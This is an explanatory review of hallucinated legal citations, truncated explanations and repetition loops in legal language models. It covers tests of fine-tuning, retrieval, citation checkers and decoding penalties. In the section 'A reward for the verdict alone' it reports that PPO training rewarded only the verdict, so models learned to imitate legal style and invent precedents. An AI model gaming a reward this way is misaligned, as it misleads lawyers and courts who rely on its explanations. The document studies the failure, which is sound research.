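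For GLM4, a model with 9 billion weights, the share of cited statutes whose name, number and text were all correct rose from 6.5% to 26.9% after supervised fine-tuning and to 38.4% after preference training. For Qwen2, with 7 billion weights, it rose from 7.5% to 24.2% and then to 27.4%. GPT-4o, a much stronger general model at the time, reached only 16.0%.

These are large improvements, but more than 60% of the trained models' statutes still failed the test. The test is very strict, and a model can fail by citing the right article but paraphrasing it loosely. GPT-4o mini passed on just 0.8% of its statutes, and it almost certainly did not invent all the rest. The test seems reliable, because it agreed with the majority view of three lawyers on 98 of 100 sampled answers. However, the researchers also used it to choose the training examples for the second stage, so part of the later gain may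 come from training the models to pass the test. Supervised fine-tuning also made Qwen2's statutes more accurate but less relevant, as their relevance score fell from 5.6 to 5.2 on a ten-point scale.

Statutes are also easier for a model to get right than precedents. The same few hundred provisions recur, and their wording is fixed, so a model can memorise them. An Indian court can draw on a vast number of earlier decisions, and the model would need to learn what each one held.

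High accuracy in training can also be misleading. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) trained a small model to prefer answers citing real Ukrainian statutes over copies in which software had corrupted the citations. The model picked the real version 99.7% of the time, but Ovcharov warns that the corrupted versions mostly looked wrong on the surface, so it could succeed without knowing any law.

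*NitiBench+*, published in November 2026, compares each of nine models that developers had trained further on Thai or legal text with its base or a closely related model. The models gained little legal knowledge from the extra training. One of them, GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal from the Chinese company Z.ai, invented 11.1% of the statute sections it cited from memory, compared with 14.9% for its base. But its answers from memory were slightly worse overall, and it did better than its base only when it had a search tool or the researchers supplied the right sections. With the tool, it ran 16 searches per question, compared with 10 for the base.

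OpenThai 2.0 Legal, another of the nine, showed the opposite pattern. Its base model searched about three times per question, but after legal training the model never searched, and 19.4% of the sections it cited did not exist. Fine-tuning can therefore indirectly affect how often a model invents citations, by changing whether it looks up the law.

### A reward for the verdict alone

*ReGal* fine-tuned Llama 2 on PredEx and then applied PPO, which makes rewarded answers more likely. PPO divides an answer's probability under the new model by its probability under the fine-tuned one, and limits the effect of that ratio to between 0.9 and 1.1 so that the model changes gradually.

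For judgment prediction, the reward was 1 if a second model, a legal classifier, classified the verdict as correct, and 0 otherwise. The explanation did not affect the reward, so an answer with the correct verdict would receive the same reward whether it cited a real precedent or an invented one. A sound explanation with the wrong verdict would receive 0.

The researchers observed the models inventing precedents, legal principles and facts, mainly when the case facts were sparse or ambiguous, and when a model had learned patterns that earned a reward and imitated legal style without the substance. They conclude that hallucinations were more frequent with PPO, but they report no rate for any of the models.

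Their automatic scores are also inconsistent. One results table gives the PPO model a ROUGE-1 score of 0.19 on PredEx and the supervised model 0.50, while another gives them 0.30 and 0.42. The 0.50 matches the score published with PredEx in 2024, so the supervised figures may come from different runs, but that doesn't explain why the PPO model has two scores. The PPO model scores lower than the supervised model in both tables. Neither table reports how often it got the verdict right, which was the only thing the reward measured.

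### What retrieval adds

Retrieval gives the model the text of real sources, so it no longer has to rely on memory. Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues (2025) tried this in *NyayaRAG* with cases from the Supreme Court of India. They gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 a summary of each case, then added statutes, precedents or similar cases. On cases with a single outcome, adding statutes raised prediction accuracy from 62.3% to 67.1%.

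A court or lawyer with a pending case should not expect the same benefit, because the added statutes were the ones the judge had cited in the judgment, and the prompt for the summaries asked for the court's decision as well as the facts. When the model received only the facts, accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.6% after statutes and precedents were added. The results for precedents alone are unusable because the same figures appear under another setting with the labels swapped. Accuracy in predicting outcomes also doesn't measure whether an explanation cites the law correctly.

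Magesh and colleagues examined the citations themselves. Between March and May 2024 they put about 200 questions to three commercial research tools with retrieval and graded the answers by hand. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on a third. GPT-4 without retrieval did worse than all three. These rates are now history, but the reasons for the errors still matter:

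- The search may find the wrong text. Most search systems look for similar wording, but a passage with similar wording may come from another jurisdiction or from a decision that a higher court has overruled.
- The answer may be spread over many documents. Case law develops through a series of decisions, and for a new question no document may contain the answer.
- The model may misread what it receives. Lexis+ AI described a California precedent as good law and cited as support the very decision that had overturned it.

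The researchers also asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool gave a working link to a real case, but a different judge had decided it.

Retrieval has since nearly eliminated citations of nonexistent statute sections in the strongest systems. *NitiBench+* gave 33 models a tool that searched Thai statutes as they stood when each case arose, and all 13 proprietary models then cited nonexistent sections at a rate of zero or close to it. These models had more trouble finding the right sections, with F1 scores between 0.46 and 0.66 when their citations were compared with the sections the court relied on. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of cited sections that match the court's, with recall, the share of the court's sections that the model found.

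The models could misapply the correct sections even when the prompt included them. With those sections in the prompt, the proprietary models reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers, and the open models in 39% to 79%.

Small models benefited least from the search tool. Six models did worse with it than without it, and five of those had 8 billion weights, about the size of the Indian models. Most of the six never used the tool. One searched regularly but could not use the results.

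Amended laws are a further difficulty. In a separate experiment, Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open models the correct sections in either the old or the current wording. On 428 questions where an amendment had changed the relevant rule, the average score was 0.45 points out of 10 lower with the current wording than with the old. The match between the cited and correct section numbers barely changed, so checking section numbers alone would miss this error.

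### Error rates in recent tests

Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, had three models write 189 answers to 21 exam questions. A law school graduate then checked every law and precedent mentioned in the answers. Of 441 mentions of precedents, 295 (66.9%) were wrong, compared with 381 of 2,575 mentions of laws (14.8%). This difference is consistent with models learning what appears often in their training data, since the main codes appear far more often than most individual decisions.

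The study is from 2026, but it tested GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, which date from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's o3 produced 60% of all mentions of legal authorities and 80% of the errors. Without examples or statutes in the prompt, it mentioned about 32 authorities per answer and got 11 of them wrong, while GPT-4o mentioned about five and got fewer than one wrong. Yet the law professors who graded the answers gave o3 higher marks, so a low number of false citations is not in itself a sign of good legal work, since a model can avoid them all by citing nothing.

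Supplying the relevant statutes reduced the errors. For o3, the share of wrong mentions fell from 30.8% with sample answers alone to 22.8% with sample answers and statutes. For Claude 3 Opus it fell from 17.6% to 5.1%.

The table lists these figures alongside results from two tests that use different definitions. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 case citations. The Thai figures come from *NitiBench+* and cover statute sections that models cited from memory.

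| Test | Model | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese bar exam | GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus combined | False mention of a precedent | 295 of 441 (66.9%) |
| Japanese bar exam | GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus combined | False mention of a law | 381 of 2,575 (14.8%) |
| US legal drafting | GPT-4o, 2024 version | Nonexistent case or mismatched name | 1.23% |
| US legal drafting | GPT-5.1 | Nonexistent case or mismatched name | 6.57% |
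| Thai law | Claude Fable 5.1 | Nonexistent section | 0 of 6,157 |
| Thai law | Claude Fable 5.2 | Nonexistent section | 1 of 4,940 |
| Thai law | Gemini 4 Argon | Nonexistent section | 1 of 3,692 |
| Thai law | OpenThaiGPT 8B | Nonexistent section | 23.8% |
| Thai law | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Nonexistent section | 53.0% |

On the American tasks, the earliest ChatGPT models invented about 25% of their citations. The rate then fell to 1.23% before rising to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, an increase too large to be chance. This may be partly because newer models cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, than the earliest models did. Liu and colleagues conclude that the problem will not disappear as models improve. But the newest model in their study dates from 2025, and the Thai results show that by late 2026 the best models had almost stopped inventing statutes.

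It is less clear whether the same is true of precedents. In Chen's test of May 2026, even the best models scored below 7 out of 100 at recalling or completing case citations from memory. That test required the exact authority, which is much harder than citing any real one. The Thai test checks only that a section exists, so a real section on the wrong subject passes. It also leaves out citations that the statute collection could not confirm or rule out.

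Small open models do worse. Several still invent a fifth or more of the sections of Thai law they cite, although they are years newer than the Llama 2 model used in PredEx. None of the three tests in the table covers Indian precedents, so they give no direct estimate of the rate for INLegalLlama or related models.

### Automatic checks

The simplest check extracts each citation and looks it up in a database. This works well for invented cases if the database is complete, but an incomplete database can make real citations look invented. Ovcharov, who works for a Ukrainian legal AI company, took 400 answers from four commercial models and looked up their statute citations in a collection drawn from Ukrainian court decisions. When the collection held about 467,000 citation records, 15% to 21% of the citations seemed to be invented. Ten weeks later, the collection had grown to 331 million records,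 and the rate for the same answers was between 0.1% and 1.1%.

All 54 citations flagged by the early version were real, according to a separate register of legislation. The larger version flagged four, of which two were invented, one was real but had not been cited by any court in the collection, and one may have been a repealed provision. Ovcharov was correcting high rates he had published in an earlier version of the paper, which makes the correction more credible. *Falkor-IRAC*, the proposal for checking Indian precedents, would have the same weakness if its collection of judgments had gaps.

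Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in the United States. Their test included 132 correct citations that did not turn up in a lookup on CourtListener, a free database. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as false. GPT-5, which more often looked for other evidence, flagged 25.0%.

Detecting a misused case takes more work. The checker has to identify the claim the case is cited for, find the relevant passage in the source and decide whether it supports that claim. It can check a quotation by searching for the exact words, but it needs a copy with the official page numbers to check a pinpoint citation. Liu and colleagues built a test for such checkers from 1,000 excerpts of American appeal briefs, half of which they altered to contain errors, and 300 statements about what a case held. They let the models search legal databases and the web.

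Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, had the best overall result, with an F1 score of 68.8%. It found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were right. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were right. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented holdings, but just 52.8% of wrong page references. Free copies of judgments often lack page numbers, so a better model alone would not solve the problem of missed page errors.

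About a quarter of the citations in this test were false. The share in practice is probably lower, which would make false alarms a bigger problem. Given 1,000 citations of which 250 are false, a checker that catches 84% of false citations and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones would raise 210 correct alarms and about 38 false ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 were false, it would raise about 8 correct alarms and 50 false ones.

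An earlier detector by Hou and colleagues uses a language model, prompted with up to 20 labelled examples, to classify whole paragraphs of legal analysis. The categories distinguish text that conflicts with its sources, text that conflicts with the instructions or the earlier part of the document, and text that differs from the human original but is still acceptable. The researchers report an F1 score of 67% and a precision of 80%.

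These figures come from a test set of only 20 paragraphs, so a single paragraph can shift them noticeably. The best F1 and the best precision also came from different underlying models. The labelled examples include the human-written paragraph from the same place, which would not exist for a new draft. When the researchers ran the detector on text by GPT-4o and Llama 3 in 2024, it found hallucinations in about 80% of the paragraphs, but their broad definition of hallucination covers faults of style and repetition as well as false law.

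## Explanations cut off before they are finished

A citation checker can test only the law that an explanation contains. If the software stops a model before it writes an exception or a conclusion, the explanation may be misleading even if every citation is correct.

Input truncation removes part of the case before the model reads it, and output truncation stops the answer before the model has finished it. A reader can often see that an answer breaks off, but may not be able to tell from the answer that the model never received some of the facts.

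### The token budget in PredEx

PredEx had both problems. At about 1.3 tokens per English word, its budget was as follows.

| | Tokens | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Average test judgment | 4,422 | about 3,400 |
| Context window | 4,096 | about 3,150 |
| Part of the judgment given to the model | about 1,300 | 1,000 |
| Output limit | 512 | about 390 |

The model therefore received about 29% of an average test judgment. The longest test judgment has 83,657 tokens, and the model received less than 2% of it.

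The true shares may be smaller, because the researchers seem to use "tokens" and "words" interchangeably. *NyayaAnumana & INLegalLlama* gives the average length of its own collection as 2,061 tokens in one table and 2,061 words in another. If the PredEx lengths are also in words, an average test judgment has about 5,700 tokens, of which the model received 23%.

The cut was also larger than the context window required. A 1,300-token excerpt and a 512-token answer total about 1,800 tokens, so with its short instruction the fine-tuned model had about 2,000 tokens left.

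### Which part of the case to keep

The sugar judgment shows what each option would lose. It opens with the order under challenge and the dispute over the workers' dues. It then discusses precedents on pledges, the statutory sections and the Cane Commissioner's powers, and it ends with the court's conclusion and order. Keeping only the start would lose the conclusion, while keeping only the end would lose the history of the dispute and probably some of the authorities. A developer could also keep both ends and drop the middle, but that would remove most of the law.

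Keeping the end of a judgment helps prediction because a single sentence there can reveal the outcome. If the court writes that the High Court was in error, the appeal has probably succeeded. An explanation also needs facts, such as who pledged the sugar and whether anyone had repaid the loan. In this case the judge repeated those facts near the end. When a judge does not, the model can only leave them out or guess, and a wrong guess is a hallucination caused by truncation.

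The earlier findings that favoured the end of a judgment came from the ILDC collection. *NyayaAnumana & INLegalLlama* later reported that some ILDC cases still contained the court's decision, which the preprocessing should have removed. A leftover decision would usually be near the end, so it may explain some of the advantage.

### How a cut can change the law

Suppose a tenant has appealed against an eviction, and a model writes this explanation: "The appeal is allowed. A landlord may end a tenancy on thirty days' notice if the rent is in arrears. This rule does not apply if the tenant pays the arrears before the hearing, as the tenant did here."

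If the output limit cuts the explanation off after the second sentence, the remaining text is grammatical and states the general rule correctly. But it supports the landlord, although the tenant won. A careful reader might notice the conflict with the outcome, but someone who copied only the rule into a letter of advice would not have the outcome to compare it with.

### Why answers reach the limit

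Nigam and colleagues blame their truncated answers on the 512-token limit, and *ReGal* used a similar limit of 500. These limits are low for a legal explanation, but may not be the only cause. The reference explanation in the sugar case is only about 260 words long, and the fine-tuned model's answer ended at the same point, well within the limit. If other references are about as long, a model that often reached 390 words may have been repeating itself or failing to stop.

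Truncation can also begin in training. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a widely used fine-tuning tool, explains that the software joins each prompt to its answer and by default keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of the combined text. A 1,000-word excerpt from a judgment takes about 1,300 tokens, so a prompt containing one would leave no room for the answer. The INLegalLlama team set a maximum of 2,096 tokens. If the team used the same excerpts as PredEx, that would leave about 800 tokens, or 600 words, for the instruction and the answer. If the two ran longer, the answer would lose its last part and its end token.

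If the cut removes the end token, the model is trained on long answers without one. If a developer shortens the answers first and then adds an end token to each, the model learns to stop in the middle of an argument and mark the text as complete.

A model can also fail to learn the end token when the training answers are whole. The usual mistake involves padding:

1. The software trains on several examples at once and fills the shorter ones with padding tokens to make them equally long.
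2. It leaves the padding out of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, because the model has nothing to learn from it.
3. Some models have no padding token, so developers often use the end token instead.
4. If the software identifies padding by its symbol, it also leaves out the real end token after each answer. Training then corrects the model on every word but never on when to stop.

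Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, advise against the common practice of padding with the end token and warn that the resulting model often continues without stopping. They used a separate padding token, and their final model always learned to end its summaries. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* has carried a similar warning, although the newer manual still describes the end token as the fallback when a model has no padding token. Llama 2, which the Indian teams used, is one of the models without a padding token. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) avoids the problem for Llama 2 by padding with the unknown-word token and keeping the end token in the loss.

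The clearest measurement of the damage comes from outside law. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) continued pretraining a model on 200 billion tokens. Most of its test scores rose, but its score on BBH, a set of reasoning problems with short answers, fell from 47.3 to 25.1, which made the model seem worse at reasoning.

The researchers then examined 5,545 of its answers. The model began with the correct answer in 69% of cases, up from 50%, but in 63% of those cases it kept writing. The extra text often began with the marker that opened a new web document in the training data. The training code had left the end token out of the loss. When the team repeated the training with only that setting corrected, the share with extra text fell to 0.3% and the BBH score rose to 66.4. The share of answers that began correctly stayed at 69%, so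 the correction had taught the model to stop but had not improved its reasoning.

This might help explain why the Indian model with only continued pretraining ran on so badly, but nobody has tested that. Fine-tuning doesn't normally prevent a model from stopping. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models hit the length limit in 0.00% of outputs in almost all its tests, while the rate for base models was at most about 4%. Frequent truncation after fine-tuning therefore suggests a low length limit or a fault in training.

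An output can also reach the token limit because the model is stuck in a repetition loop, in which case the limit ends the output but does not cause the failure. In *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, Wang, Zou and Min (2025) studied a system that used a language model to explain financial software. In 75% to 80% of runs, the model began repeating itself and continued until it reached the maximum number of tokens. Processing took 40 to 160 minutes instead of the usual 28.

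Reasoning models can also run out of space before they finish answering, because they write a long working-out first and it counts towards the same limit as the answer. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 14 billion weights that filled its 40,960-token context window 60% of the time on a programming test. If an application hides the working-out, the user sees a short answer or none, even though the model has written the equivalent of more than 30,000 words.

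### How to detect a cut

The best evidence that an explanation was cut off is the stop reason that the generation software records. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses an equivalent test, counting an answer as truncated if it has no end token within the maximum length.

This test can be wrong in both directions. A model like the one Li and colleagues studied may finish its answer and then add irrelevant text until it reaches the limit, so the test counts a complete answer as truncated. A model can also produce its end token too early, which leaves the explanation incomplete even though the stop reason looks normal. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a study of image captions, cites earlier work on machine translation in which models gave too much probability to short outputs and stopped too soon.

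If the stop reason is missing, a program can check whether the last sentence is finished. Sentences in the sugar explanation average about 32 words, or 42 tokens, so a random cut would fall at the end of a sentence only about once in 42 times. The check should catch most cuts, but it would miss the landlord example. It can also treat the full stop in "v." or "No." as the end of a sentence. If someone has trimmed the text back to the last full stop, the check won't detect the cut.

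A reader or program can also check for the parts that every explanation needs, such as the rule, its application to the facts and the conclusion. INLegalLlama's answer in the mining case would fail this check because it has no conclusion. Missing exceptions are harder to detect, since a program can't easily tell whether the model omitted one or the law has none.

None of these checks detects input truncation. To detect it, the software has to record how many tokens the full case contained and how many the model received, and it should show the lawyer the difference.

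### Remedies and their costs

Raising the output limit is the easiest remedy. The fine-tuned model in PredEx could have had a limit of 2,000 tokens, about 1,500 words, without any change to the input or the context window. This would have helped with explanations that were cut off only because they were long. With a higher limit, a model that is looping or has never learned to stop would only produce more useless text and take longer.

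A developer can split a long document into pieces. The classifiers in the Indian projects read pieces of 512 tokens, each overlapping the next by 100, so an average test judgment needs 11 pieces. *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain* (2022) describes a classifier that reads the last 128 pieces of 128 tokens each, or 16,384 tokens. Splitting works well for predicting an outcome, because the classifier can combine signals from all the pieces into one label. Writing an explanation is harder because the model usually has to summarise each piece and then work from the summaries, and it may leave out a fact that becomes important only under a rule many pages later. The overlap helps keep sentences at the boundaries intact but doesn't connect distant passages.

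If some text has to be removed, the software can cut between paragraphs to avoid breaking a sentence. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a 519-token prompt had to fit into 512 tokens. Their program removed the whole last paragraph and left 449 tokens, losing 70 when removing seven would have been enough. In a judgment, the lost paragraph could contain an exception to a rule.

The software can also resume generation by giving the model its unfinished answer and asking it to continue. This needs spare room in the context window, and the model may start over, repeat a passage or contradict what it wrote before. If the model was stuck in a loop when the answer was cut off, it will probably keep repeating itself, so the software should check for repetition before resuming.

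Truncation does less harm when the prompt sets a fixed structure, with the outcome, rule and exceptions first, each with a word limit, and the background last. A cut is then more likely to remove background than law. But the model may exceed the word limits, or invent something to fill a heading when the case provides no material for it.

Developers can also train a model to finish in time. The Hermes team took samples of the model's own reasoning, inserted an end-of-reasoning marker at 30,000 tokens, and trained the model to produce the marker there. The model reached the limit less often but lost some accuracy.

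In reinforcement learning, the reward can fall as an answer approaches the limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a formula for this, where *r* is the original reward, *n* is the answer's length and λ sets the largest penalty:

r_new = r − λ · max(0, (n − n_safe) / (n_max − n_safe))

With a safe length of 400 tokens and a limit of 512, an answer of 456 tokens receives a penalty of half of λ. Researchers disagree about whether to penalise answers that hit the limit. The *Guide* describes a method that excludes them from training, because penalising them would also penalise the correct text before the cut. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that penalising them made the model use fewer tokens without harming its later progress. For legal explanations, any length penalty also risks teaching a model to leave out qualifications.

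### What longer context windows have solved

By 2026, several commercial models can accept about a million tokens at once. They could read any judgment in PredEx whole, since the longest has 117,733 tokens, or about 153,000 if that figure is a word count. Input truncation is now mostly avoidable for single judgments, though a full trial record with exhibits can still be too long. Even when the whole file fits, the model may not use a fact from the middle of it.

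Output can still be cut off with a larger window, because the output limit is a separate setting and enlarging the window doesn't train a model to stop. The Hermes model had a window ten times the size of the one in PredEx, but still filled it in most of its attempts at the programming test.

Small models that a court or firm fine-tunes on its own machines benefit less from large context windows. Long training examples need more memory, so developers have a reason to keep them short, and the default limit in Hugging Face's current manual is still 1,024 tokens. A model with a very large window can therefore still be trained on judgments and explanations that the training software has cut short.

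## Explanations that repeat themselves

A repetition loop is easy to spot, unlike a missing exception. Loops are harder to prevent in legal text because many of the usual remedies also suppress words that a lawyer has to repeat.

### How a loop starts and why it continues

A model predicts each token from the text so far, including its own output. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how this affects repetition. They trained a model with 750 million weights on Wikipedia articles, fed it sentences repeated up to 100 times, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. In the second copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than in the first. The probabilities rose with further copies, then levelled off. Even strings of random words showed the effect, but it was stronger for sentences that had a higher probability to begin with. Human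 writers almost never repeat a whole sentence straight away, and the rate in the Wikipedia text was 0.02%.

Suppose a model explaining the eviction case has written "The notice was valid." and must choose its next sentence. The probabilities below are invented, and each is for a whole sentence chosen at once.

| Copies already written | Probability of another copy | Probability of the likeliest new sentence |
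|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely option, so it writes another copy every time, even at the first step, where all the other sentences together had a 70% chance. With sampling, the chance of adding five copies in a row is 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.80 × 0.92 × 0.97, or about 12%. But if the model gets that far and the probability stays at 0.97, it will write another 32 copies on average before it moves on.

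### Training text and copying circuits

One family of explanations blames the training text. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, sorted several text collections by how repetitive they were and trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on each part. The more repetitive the training text, the more the model repeated itself. They measured repetition as

rep-n = 1 − (number of different n-word sequences) / (total number of n-word sequences)

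One of their collections, FreeLaw, consists of American court opinions, so its results are the most direct evidence on legal text. The rep-2 score was 2.8% in the human-written opinions and 51.7% in text that GPT-2 generated with greedy decoding after training on them. When the researchers retrained the model with many of the repeated words in the preceding text hidden, rep-2 fell to 10.2%. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen words reduced it only to 38.8%. Learning from repeated words is therefore a cause of the problem, although hiding them also made the model worse at predicting real text.

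Court opinions had a lower rep-2 than human-written Wikipedia text (3.6%), but the model trained on opinions repeated itself slightly more than the one trained on Wikipedia. The amount of repetition in the training text therefore can't fully explain how much a model repeats itself.

The other family of explanations concerns circuits inside the network that copy text. The best known is the induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current words and makes whatever followed them more likely. This helps the model reproduce a party's name, but it can also keep a loop going. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, found that during a loop some attention heads, the components that weight earlier tokens, concentrate on a short stretch of recent text. The software stores its calculations for that stretch and reuses them. When the researchers deleted the repeated stretch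 from this store, the loop rate fell by more than 90 percentage points on prompts designed to cause loops. This is good evidence about why loops persist, but it doesn't explain how the heads came to behave this way.

*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, September 2026) compares 17 existing models. The test started each model from 96 random pairs of tokens, repeatedly added the most likely next token given only the last two, and counted how many starts ended in one token repeating forever. Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M are similar in size and were trained on the same collection of text, but 43% of starts ended this way for Pythia and 5% for GPT-Neo. Larger and smaller models from the two families differed in the same way. Training text and size together therefore don't determine this kind of repetition.

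The comparison can't settle much more than that. It covers only finished models, so it can't refute an experiment in which researchers changed the training and saw the output change. The models also differ in their tokenizers and training schedules, which might explain the result. The test uses no prompt, while a legal model is given hundreds of words of a judgment, and Vera Zúñiga reports that a prompt of just nine tokens can change the result. Both families of explanation could also be true, since a network could learn its copying circuits from repetition in the training text.

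### Fine-tuning and reasoning traces

Fine-tuning can make loops rarer or more common. Li and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, the model that the PredEx and INLegalLlama teams used. Its rep-2 was 47.8% before fine-tuning. Training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, lowered it to 15.1%, while training on instructions built from Wikipedia articles raised it to 54.1%. The Wikipedia set was nearly twice as repetitive as Alpaca.

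This fits what happened with INLegalLlama, which wrote "The order is upheld" eleven times after continued pretraining but did not loop in this way after supervised fine-tuning. The desired answers in PredEx are passages from judgments, so they may be closer to the Wikipedia set than to Alpaca and protect less well against loops. Both points are inferences from general models, because nobody has varied the repetition in a legal training set and measured the effect on the explanations. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) describes loops as especially visible in small models on local machines and in models with compressed weights. The Indian models are small and compressed, but no one has tested whether that caused their loops.

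Loops have also returned in models trained on reasoning traces, the long working-out that precedes an answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (December 2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested open reasoning models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. They collected 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

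Every model looped at low temperature. Among models based on Qwen, the one with 1.5 billion weights looped 76% of the time and the one with 32 billion looped 37% of the time. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model whose traces it was trained on looped in 4%. Hard problems caused more loops than easy ones (51% against 13% for OpenThinker3-1.5B). If the small model had learned its teacher's behaviour accurately, it would have looped about as rarely, so the researchers conclude that errors in learning are a key cause.

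They show how such an error can cause repetition. Suppose that at some point the training traces take the correct next step 70% of the time and go back to the start 30% of the time. If the model has learned how to go back but not which of five possible next steps is correct, it splits the 70% among the five, giving each 14%. Going back is then the most likely single option, so greedy decoding chooses it again and again. A small model that the researchers trained to find paths through a graph behaved like this. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, whereas picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%.

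In a second version of the task, no step was hard to learn and the model only had to try the five paths in any order. It still slightly favoured the same paths each time it returned, so greedy decoding kept revisiting them and succeeded 44% of the time. Sampling raised the success rate to about 99%.

A legal model could be in the first situation when it can't predict which rule or precedent should come next but can easily restate its last point. The output in the Indian mining case, which kept restating that the High Court should have refused relief, looks like an example. But this too is an inference, drawn from mathematics problems and artificial graphs.

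### Changing how the software chooses tokens

The simplest remedy is to sample at a higher temperature, which gives the model more chances to leave a loop. Pipis and colleagues found that this reduced looping in every reasoning model they tested, but they call it a stopgap because the errors in learning remain. On the graph task, when the training traces included some exploration, the small model's answers at temperature 1 still averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. In a legal explanation, the extra randomness would also affect names, dates and section numbers.

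Truncated sampling, such as top-k or top-p, limits the damage. Another common rule of this kind is min-p, which keeps a token only if

p(token) ≥ β · p(most likely token)

With β at 0.1, min-p keeps only tokens that are at least a tenth as probable as the most likely token. In the table above, it would remove every new sentence after four copies, because 0.03 is less than a tenth of 0.92. Min-p is meant to filter out nonsense, but it can therefore also stop the model from leaving a loop.

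A repetition penalty lowers the raw score *z* of every token that has already appeared. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, gives the usual formula, with θ as the strength:

z′ = z / θ if z is zero or positive, and z′ = z · θ if z is negative

A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the scores of tokens that have already appeared, and a frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each time the token has appeared. These penalties ignore word order. Once "notice" has appeared, they penalize its next use equally whether it is in a loop or in a new and necessary sentence.

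The DRY penalty, named after the phrase "don't repeat yourself", does consider order. It applies only when a token would continue a sequence that has already appeared. If the last *n* tokens match an earlier passage, and the candidate token is the one that came next in that passage, the software subtracts

λ · b^(n − a)

from the candidate's score, provided *n* is at least *a*. With the default settings of λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and a = 2, a match of two tokens costs 0.8 points, a match of five costs 4.3 and a match of eight costs 23. To protect formatting, a match can't extend across a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk.

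Weidmann, who invented DRY, and colleagues tested it on three models with up to 7 billion weights. The share of steps that extended an earlier sequence of at least four tokens fell from 12.4% to 6.5% with DRY, and to 8.3% with an ordinary repetition penalty. Changing the same number of scores without looking for matching sequences had almost no effect, which shows that DRY works because of the matching.

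### When a loop can no longer end

In October 2026, Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, asked when a model that has started looping can still get out. If Q₁ is the probability of writing one more copy, Q₂ that of writing the next and so on, then

P(at least m more copies) = Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Q_m

If every factor reaches exactly 1, the loop is locked and will continue until the output limit. Sampling without truncation never locks a loop, because another token always has some chance of being chosen. Top-p sampling at 0.9 locks the loop once the repeated token reaches a probability of 0.9, because no other token is then permitted. In the eviction example, this happens after four copies. A real sentence locks only when all of its tokens reach the threshold.

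Chen and Wang repeated sentences and pieces of structured text up to 200 times in eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. With top-p set to 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the samples locked, depending on the model. Lowering the temperature makes locking easier. When a temperature of 0.7 is applied before top-p, a probability of about 0.82 is enough for locking.

But a loop can run to the limit without being locked. When Qwen3-4B wrote lists, tables and other structured text at temperature 0.6 without truncation, 53 of 360 outputs looped to the 3,000-token limit. With the developers' recommended settings, 59 did.

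The study also explains why some penalties fail to stop loops. A presence penalty of 1 raises the locking threshold only from 0.9 to about 0.96, which many loops also exceed. A penalty that keeps growing will eventually let the model leave the loop. DRY grows with the length of the match, but every line break or colon resets it, so it stays small in loops made of short lines. When a loop had eight tokens between such breaks, only 0.2% of the locked samples stayed locked under DRY. With six tokens, 61% did, and with four or fewer, more than 90% did. DRY could therefore fail on an explanation written as short numbered findings, although the study did not test legal text.

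Chen and Wang propose adding a second penalty to DRY, one that grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred, regardless of line breaks. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, this reduced the number of outputs with loops from 167 to 34, and the number that looped until they reached the output limit from 150 to none.

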